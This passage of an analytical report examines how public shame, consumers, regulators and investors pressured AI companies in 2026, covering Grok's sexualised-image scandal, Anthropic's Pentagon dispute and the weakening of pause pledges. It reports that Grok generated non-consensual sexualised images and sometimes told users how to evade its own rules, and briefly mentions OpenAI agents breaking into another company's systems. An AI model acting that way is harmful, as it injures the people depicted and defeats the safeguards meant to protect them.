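| 15–16 January | Campaigners ask Apple and Google to remove the apps | A victim sues xAI; the Philippines blocks Grok | – |
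| 21 January to 1 February | Researchers and press publish the estimates above | All three countries lift their blocks; the Commission opens an investigation | xAI promises the Philippines to remove some tools |
| 16–19 March | – | Three American teenagers sue xAI | xAI limits image generation in Grok's app and website to subscribers |

By 8 January xAI had faced almost every kind of pressure short of a ban or a formal investigation. Newspapers had covered the images for a week, and Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) had published the hourly count on 7 January. Ofcom's deadline was 9 January (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). We can't tell from the order of events whether shame or the regulators produced the first restriction.

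Limiting Grok's image feature on X to subscribers was a small concession. It cut the number of images significantly, but critics replied that X was now charging for abuse. People who did not pay could still make such images with X's separate editing button and in Grok's own app and website.

The change on 14 January is easier to attribute, because the coverage was nearly two weeks old by then, whereas the national blocks and formal investigations were new. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. On 14 January, California's announcement came before X's. DW also reports that the European Commission commented on X's "additional measures" before X announced them, which suggests that X had told the regulator first.

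The wording of the promises also suggests that the companies were responding more to the law than to concern for their reputations. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, X promised to block the creation of such images "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have little reason to limit the block to those places, since people elsewhere would also hear about the images. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that there had been little government intervention in the United States by 19 January. Reporters found that the app still made the images there after the announcement.

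One part of the change does look like a response to embarrassment. X said that nobody anywhere would be able to get pictures of real people in revealing clothing from Grok's public account, where anyone could see the images. The app and website, where people made them in private, kept looser rules.

The blocks worked as an exchange, because governments made a specific demand and controlled the access that the company wanted back. Malaysia's regulator rejected X's replies of 7 and 9 January because they relied on users to report images and ignored the risks in the tool's design, Marketing-Interactive reported. The regulator said Grok would stay restricted until effective safeguards were in place, and it restored access on 23 January after X announced further safeguards. The Philippines lifted its block after five days.

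In Britain, Ofcom had no power to investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in part. xAI still restricted the app after talks with the regulator, according to Ofcom's October 2026 update, and later blocked pornographic image generation for people with British internet addresses. Strictly, this was pressure without legal authority, although Ofcom was investigating X at the same time and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The update is also Ofcom's account of its own work, so it may overstate the regulator's influence.

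Informal pressure still mattered because it gave the governments evidence and a reason to act quickly. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports" of the images when it opened its case. Virginia's lawsuit in November 2026 relied on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX*. Without the journalists and campaigners, the blocks would probably have come later, if at all.

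### The sanction that Apple and Google did not use

Apple and Google could have hurt xAI faster than any regulator by removing Grok and X from the stores where most people get their phone apps. Daring Fireball's *Why Are Grok and X Still Available in App Stores?* (2026) reported that both apps were still available on 8 January and that neither company had answered questions about them. Three Democratic senators asked for the apps to be removed, and on 15 January a coalition of campaign groups made the same request, arguing that the images broke the stores' own rules. Meanwhile, Grok was climbing Apple's rankings.

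Removing the apps would have been an informal sanction with a very large L, but the decision lay with two companies that may have had reasons to avoid a fight with Musk. In the most serious cases, British law lets Ofcom ask a court to order advertisers, payment providers or internet providers to withdraw from a platform, even if they would not do so voluntarily.

### Slow penalties and leaky fixes

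The formal cases moved far more slowly than the blocks. In October 2026 Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was unresolved in December. That month Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asked whether Europe needed its new ban on "nudification" tools or only needed to enforce its existing rules. None of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the Act had assessed Grok.

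An earlier case suggests that a completed penalty can lead a company to offer remedies, though slowly. The Commission fined X €120m in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and refusing to give researchers data. It accepted X's proposed remedies for these faults seven months later, in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

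The fixes to Grok were less complete. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told they had not consented. Virginia's investigators reported that the chatbot applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to evade them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

xAI says that it acted promptly when it learned of the misuse and that explicit images made without consent have "no place on X or in Grok". Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. In a suit by the British member of parliament Jess Asato, the company argues that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy, and that users, not the company, decided what their prompts contained (Hindustan Times, *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*). It has also sued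 people it accuses of misusing Grok.

### Usage rose during the scandal

Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows a similar rise in Grok's share of daily users, from 12% to a record 15.2%. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than on the same days in December. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

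Grok's share of the American market had already been growing, from 1.9% a year earlier, by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month. In January it grew by 3.8 points. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason for Grok's growth, and some new users may have wanted the new image tools only for innocent purposes. The scandal may therefore not have caused the jump, but new customers clearly outnumbered any it drove away.

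When the lapse is a feature that some people want, news of it also works as advertising. For that audience L is negative, which is worse for informal sanctions than a small L. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to. That is only a suspicion, but given the usage figures it is not absurd.

Pressure from staff may have hurt xAI more than pressure from customers. Herald Business reports that some engineers left because of Grok's sexual content. Six of xAI's twelve co-founders had also left by mid-February, though Reuters did not link their departures to the images. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a push to hire more safety staff afterwards, but Herald Business reports that the safety team shrank further.

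### The SpaceX listing

In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1tn and xAI at $250bn. That price is weak evidence of what xAI was worth after the scandal, because Musk controlled both sides of the deal. SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June was a better test.

SpaceX had to warn investors that official inquiries into the images could bring lawsuits and shut it out of some countries, as had already happened, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It had also set aside $530m for possible litigation losses, partly to cover complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That figure dates from December, before most of the lawsuits were filed.

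On 11 June SpaceX raised $75bn in the largest listing ever, selling shares at $135 each (Bloomberg, *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time*, 2026). On the same day Canada's privacy commissioner announced that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law. The shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, to $160.95, and Michigan Public (2026) put the company's value above $2tn.

The reserve was 0.7% of the money raised, but the listing is not evidence that the scandal cost investors nothing. SpaceX had no public share price in January, so nobody can run an event study on the news. The shares might also have sold for more without the scandal. xAI made up a fifth of the merged company's value in February. If the scandal had cut xAI's value by 10%, SpaceX would have been worth about 2% less, a difference far too small to detect in a debut like this one.

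SOC Investment Group wrote a letter criticising SpaceX's IPO filing for leaving out information, including whether the company had considered writing down xAI's assets (Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). This concern was about the value of the shares, as one would expect from investors.

### Why shame cost xAI so little

The result broadly fits the British finding that companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders, since most of the people in the images had bought nothing from xAI. But many victims were ordinary users of X, and Grok's figures can't show whether users or advertisers left X. SpaceX's warning to investors also resembles the pollution cases, because the costs it linked to the images were mostly legal.

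Three features of this company may have reduced the loss further. One was Musk's firm control, as he kept 82.4% of the votes after the listing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This probably explains why the safety teams' warnings failed. OpenAI's staff could overrule their board in 2023 because they and the investors acted together and had somewhere else to go, but neither an investor vote nor a threat from a few safety staff would have removed Musk. His control doesn't explain why users stayed, because they could leave without a vote.

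Grok's brand better explains why the images did limited damage to xAI's reputation. xAI sold Grok as an edgier alternative to its rivals, with a "Spicy" mode for images, and had already released Grok 4 without the promised safety report. A scandal damages a company's reputation when customers learn something new from it, and few people can have chosen Grok because they thought it was cautious. A developer that advertises its caution would probably have lost more over the same images. This implies that reputational pressure is strongest on the companies that least need it, and that a company can reduce its exposure by promising little.

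Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026) describes investors as buying into a combined space, satellite and AI business, so they had reason to care about xAI's prospects. But they had little reason to care about xAI's conduct unless it threatened revenue, and its usage had gone up in January.

xAI did respond to some kinds of pressure. It made concessions within days when countries cut off its access to their users. Those countries could act so quickly because Grok was posting the evidence in public, thousands of times an hour. A skipped test on an unreleased model would leave no comparable public evidence.

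## The 2026 Pentagon dispute and the choices of customers

Grok gained users while its images were in the news, which suggests that consumers rarely punish an AI company for harming strangers. Weeks later, many consumers did react to a dispute over military AI. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on the use of its model Claude, and OpenAI signed a contract in its place. Some people deleted ChatGPT and many more downloaded Claude. But the Pentagon was also a customer, and it had used its power to punish Anthropic for keeping those limits.

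### Two limits and a deadline

In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200m each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the military reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that it then argued with Anthropic for months over certain other uses.

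On 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive named two uses that the company would not allow (Amodei, 2026). The first was mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values even where the law permits it. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. He objected mainly that current models are too unreliable, and accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

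The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Amodei wrote that it had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to force the company to drop its safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as a necessity.

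A Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. In public, then, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could hold the military to those limits, and hardly at all about the limits themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest contract language would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will". There is a good case for the Pentagon's position, because an elected government, rather than a software company, answers for military decisions.

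On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day and published parts of it on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": Anthropic's two limits and a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract nevertheless allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

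Since the department writes its own policy, that clause alone restrains it very little. OpenAI's answer was that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. It also relied on technical control. Its models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates and security-cleared staff involved, and it argued that autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. Filters that the supplier runs are probably worth more than a sentence in a contract, although a weapon with a network connection could in principle consult a model in the cloud. Critics doubted that the limits would hold under existing law and policy, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

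On 2 March OpenAI added wording that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, which Amodei had identified as a gap four days earlier. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. Public pressure probably contributed, since the change came during the worst of the reaction. But OpenAI kept the contract and presented the change as a clarification, and it was easy to make because the Pentagon already denied any interest in such surveillance.

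OpenAI also said it had told the government not to designate Anthropic and to offer the same terms to every developer. Press reports described an open letter in which hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's two limits, and a court brief in which more than thirty staff of the two companies supported its lawsuit. Such support is unusual because employees have little commercial reason to defend a competitor. But the signatories were a small minority of the two workforces, whereas 97% of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave in November 2023, and OpenAI's management could sign the agreement without risking the company.

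### Downloads, deletions and subscriptions

The best figures on consumers come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

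These percentages can make the effect sound larger than it was, because Sensor Tower did not publish the number of deletions. If 0.1% of users delete the app on a normal day, a 295% rise would mean that about 0.4% deleted it that Saturday. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but people may use it less at weekends, and the total was only 2% below the previous week's.

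ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Consumers could therefore reward Anthropic much more easily than they could hurt OpenAI.

Claude's lead over ChatGPT in daily downloads lasted only days, but deletions of ChatGPT stayed high for weeks. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, found that Claude led from 1 to 5 March and that ChatGPT had led every day since, by a much narrower margin than before. (Sensor Tower's own March post gave 2 March as the first day of Claude's lead.) Deletions of ChatGPT peaked at roughly three times their average in the week of 9 to 15 March. In April they were still 132% higher than a year earlier, compared with 413% in the peak month, according to Sensor Tower figures carried by TechYes. By June they were close to their average again, according to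 TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*

Card payments by about 28 million American consumers suggest that Claude's paying customers increased by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, with growth continuing after the March spike, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Claude's share of the American market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

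The dispute does not explain all of this. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, before the talks collapsed. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also cites new products and viral marketing, and dates the steepest growth in subscribers to late January and February, when the dispute was one of several things drawing attention to Claude. Google's Gemini was not involved in the dispute but also gained users, largely because Google builds it into Android phones.

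### How large the boycott was

QuitGPT, a campaign to abandon ChatGPT, began before the Pentagon deal. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to the news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5m to a political committee supporting Trump. The campaign had about 17,000 pledges at that stage. Some people who left after the Pentagon deal were therefore also objecting to OpenAI's politics.

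The campaign's claimed numbers grew quickly after the deal, and its supporters and the press disagreed about what they counted. On 2 March, Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported that 1.5 million people had "taken action", which included sharing messages about the boycott. Common Dreams described the same number as people who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT. The claim soon reached 2.5 million, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes that this included people who had only pledged to leave or posted about the boycott. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* says that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. *Raving Against the Machine*, in the sympathetic newsletter psstpsst, later put cancellations at more than four million. Nobody outside the campaign seems to have verified any of these numbers.

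Even if the campaign's March claim of 2.5 million people was accurate, that was about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered more than 900 million at the time. By September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The increase of about 300 million in half a year was 120 times the number of people the campaign had claimed.

Paying customers matter more to revenue. If 1.5 million people cancelled a $20 monthly plan and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would lose $360m. Its finance chief had put annualised revenue above $20bn for 2025, so the loss would be under 2%. Still, $360m is more than the Pentagon contract, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, valued at up to $200m. If the campaign's figure was right, the deal may have lost money at first. If only a third of those people cancelled and stayed away, the loss was $120m,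 less than the contract's maximum value. OpenAI also had reasons beyond this contract to want the government's goodwill, and it did not withdraw.

Anthropic's stake was small in the same sense. It announced on 12 February that its revenue was running at $14bn a year, so the whole $200m was about 1.4% of a year's revenue. By May the annual rate had passed $47bn. The same refusal would have hurt a younger company, or one that depended on government work, much more.

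### Why consumers could act this time

People could form an opinion on whether AI should monitor Americans or fire weapons by itself without reading a system card, and both companies had announced their positions, so nobody had to uncover them. In the condition d × r × a × L > G, d was about 1 and r was unusually high. Surveillance also threatened the customers themselves, unlike most harms in safety frameworks.

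Switching was also easy, because the alternative was a free download and Claude had recently added a feature for importing a user's history from another chatbot. Consumers saw a difference between the two companies. MediaPost argues that consumer boycotts rarely work even when people understand the product and have an alternative, and that most AI users lack both. The small effect on ChatGPT's total supports this. But the thousands of people who did switch had both, which probably explains why they switched.

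A technical lapse seldom meets these conditions. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, a customer who wanted to switch in response would have had to know what the report should contain and then find a supplier with better practices. Google had just released a model without its promised report. ChatGPT's audience was larger in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, than in March.

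Simplicity also has a drawback, because consumers may reward a position they have misunderstood. Some people who downloaded Claude may have thought Anthropic was refusing to take part in war, although Amodei had emphasised in his statement how widely the military used Claude and offered to continue with the two limits in place. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

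That use has drawn the harshest criticism of Anthropic's position. Critics point to a reported link between Claude and the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and argue that limits allowing this were worth little. Anthropic's answer rests on a principle Amodei stated just before the war, that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The two limits covered domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so they would not have applied to a model that helped human planners choose targets abroad.

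The answer is consistent, and the military's use of Claude in the war does not by itself show that Claude helped choose the school. But the answer also implies that much of the criticism is right. If a model is too unreliable to select targets alone, it can also mislead a person who approves its suggestions in a hurry, and Anthropic's limits did not address that risk. Consumers who switched to Claude had no practical way to judge it.

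### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude was an informal sanction that any customer could impose. Its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was different, because it used legal powers to affect Anthropic's dealings with other companies. The department relied on two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10, which governs the military, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the use of each in a separate lawsuit on 9 March, and the courts disagreed with each other.

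| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful, permanently blocked | 25 September: upheld by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have bad intent? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the failed contract talks |

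The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company outside that transaction. She also struck down Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

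The appeals court considered only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court accepted evidence of two incidents. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's criticism of the decision, reports that the court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier.

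In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three earlier rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

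### When a customer punishes restraint

The designation could hurt Anthropic most through its effect on defence contractors. Harris and Cho report that some contractors stopped using Claude after Hegseth's announcement while others waited to see what happened. Under the surviving designation, contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report it and stop if told to. A company that does a small part of its business with the Pentagon might decide it is simpler to use another model everywhere. The $200m would not include these lost sales.

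Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI out of the military's hands. By 1 May eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models and services on classified systems. Race pressure came from these rivals, which were ready to serve a customer that Anthropic would not serve on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's limits could have constrained the Pentagon only if most of the other suppliers had insisted on them as firmly. OpenAI partly did so with its own red lines, which the Pentagon accepted. The Pentagon may therefore have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that could enforce them by refusing.

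A customer like this raises G in the condition for deterrence, because dropping a safeguard wins the contract and avoids the designation. Consumers increased what a developer would lose by dropping it. Their reaction was probably worth more to Anthropic than the Pentagon contract, but nobody could have counted on it beforehand, and another developer would have to weigh an uncertain burst of downloads against a threat that the government had shown it would carry out. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself told the court, when it asked for the rehearing, that American companies risked punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic later listed political backlash among the risks in its prospectus.

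A developer deciding whether to refuse a government customer also has to consider that the same government regulates its exports. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for everyone until the order was lifted on 30 June. The stated concern was a disputed method of bypassing the models' safeguards, and the order may have been unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

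Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two limits in Amodei's statement. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models in opposing the rehearing.

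## The withdrawal of promises to pause development

In the week that Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, it withdrew a much older promise, its September 2023 pledge to stop developing or releasing a model if adequate safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this pause pledge with commitments that mostly depend on what its competitors do. On the same day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its military limits.

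OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had made similar pledges. By the summer, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that all four companies had weakened or abandoned them. A pause probably hurts a company more than anything else a safety framework can require, because rivals carry on while the company waits. Informal sanctions therefore have to be stronger to make a company keep a pause pledge than to make it publish an overdue system card or a whistleblowing policy.

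### The old and new wording

Anthropic's pledge was part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and tied each level to dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model gained such a capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

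Anthropic had loosened some details of its policy before 2026. Originally, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that trigger into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation, and it began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three. But it kept its central promise "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

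| Company and date | What it promised | Depends on competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026, if it has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026, if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Delay until its own are as good | Yes |
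| Anthropic, February 2026, if one rival has a better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Yes |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release no model with more than medium risk after safeguards, and stop developing any with critical risk | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Possibly relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes |
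| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Put release or development on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adopt its safeguards, possibly depending on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Yes |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, if it cannot reduce the risk | Partly |

Anthropic's two new promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The promises also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is about level with a rival whose safeguards are weak. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all its close rivals have strong safeguards, so neither promise applies.

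Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other companies are already creating, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors, must both approve such a report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), emphasises that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards, but describes the researchers' initial reaction as "rather negative".

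OpenAI changed its policy ten months earlier. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

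The last condition may still allow a large drop. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and a rival released a model whose safeguards stopped 80%, OpenAI could go down to 85% and still be the more careful of the two, while letting through 15 times as many attempts as before. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges that risk. If every developer had such a clause, the others could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

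Meta's promise also depended on its rivals, though less obviously. If another developer's model already offers the same dangerous help, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables the catastrophe. Other developers' releases could therefore weaken the promise even if its wording stayed the same.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a blog post. One was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it had little evidence to persuade others to do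 the same.

Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a shift in American policy towards competitiveness and growth. Its third reason was that it might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. RAND, a research organisation, had written that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have complied easily by defining the higher levels loosely, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

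Anthropic deserves some credit for withdrawing the pledge openly. A quiet redefinition would probably have attracted less criticism, but it would have left outsiders with a worse idea of what the company would do. However, Anthropic acknowledged that it was acting before it reached the higher levels. The pledge had been relatively easy to keep while the required safeguards were manageable, and Anthropic dropped it before it could become difficult.

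All three reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

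Whether this argument is right depends mainly on whether rivals would carry on at the same speed. Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stops should slow the field somewhat. The argument also depends on how much useful safety research a company could do with the models it already has. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, and that may well be all of them. None of this shows that Anthropic is wrong, but outsiders have good reason to be wary when a company argues for a course that is also profitable for it.

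Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change more warmly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that many people accepted the new policy reluctantly, but he was "affirmatively excited" about it because the old one had perverse effects that could have grown as models improved. He thought neither version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had always called its policy a living document, and it published the new version and a list of changes. It changed the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause for any model, so in a narrow sense it never broke its promise.

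The critics had relied on a stronger commitment. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". The image comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member used the same image to explain what the new policy avoided. Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, Anthropic had kept the power to release itself from its commitment.

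Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. If that view spreads, other companies will get less credit for sincere pledges, and so will have less reason to make them.

The AI Safety Index reviewers called the four companies' changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of them, Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the new wording, since all of the companies still promise some safeguards, but it fairly describes what Anthropic's policy would allow in the worst case, where its own risk was high and a rival's was higher.

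### What the withdrawals cost

The press immediately criticised Anthropic's decision. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the company had dialled back its safety commitments, and Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism of the clause about competitors that OpenAI added in 2025.

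Anthropic's score on the AI Safety Index barely changed after its retreat on pauses. In its main recommendations, the institute told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats but did not tell OpenAI or Meta to do the same, although the reviewers had criticised all four.

Customers gave no sign of minding the change. Within days of it they were rushing to download Claude, rewarding Anthropic for keeping a different promise. Investors were not put off either. Anthropic raised $81.3bn when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Downloads and the sum raised might both have been higher if Anthropic had kept the pledge, but the Pentagon dispute and the company's rapid growth would hide any modest loss.

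Anthropic itself announced that it had changed its pause pledge, so the change was certain to become public. But people with leverage over the company were much less likely to notice and understand it than the Pentagon dispute, because a pause pledge means little to anyone who has never heard of safety levels. The Pentagon dispute also took up much of the attention Anthropic received that week.

Even people who understood the change had few ways to act on it, because leaving one company for another achieves little when all the leading companies have weakened the same promise. A researcher who wanted to work under a firm pause pledge could hardly find one at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. By contrast, OpenAI's staff could threaten to join Microsoft in November 2023, and ChatGPT's users could download Claude in March 2026.

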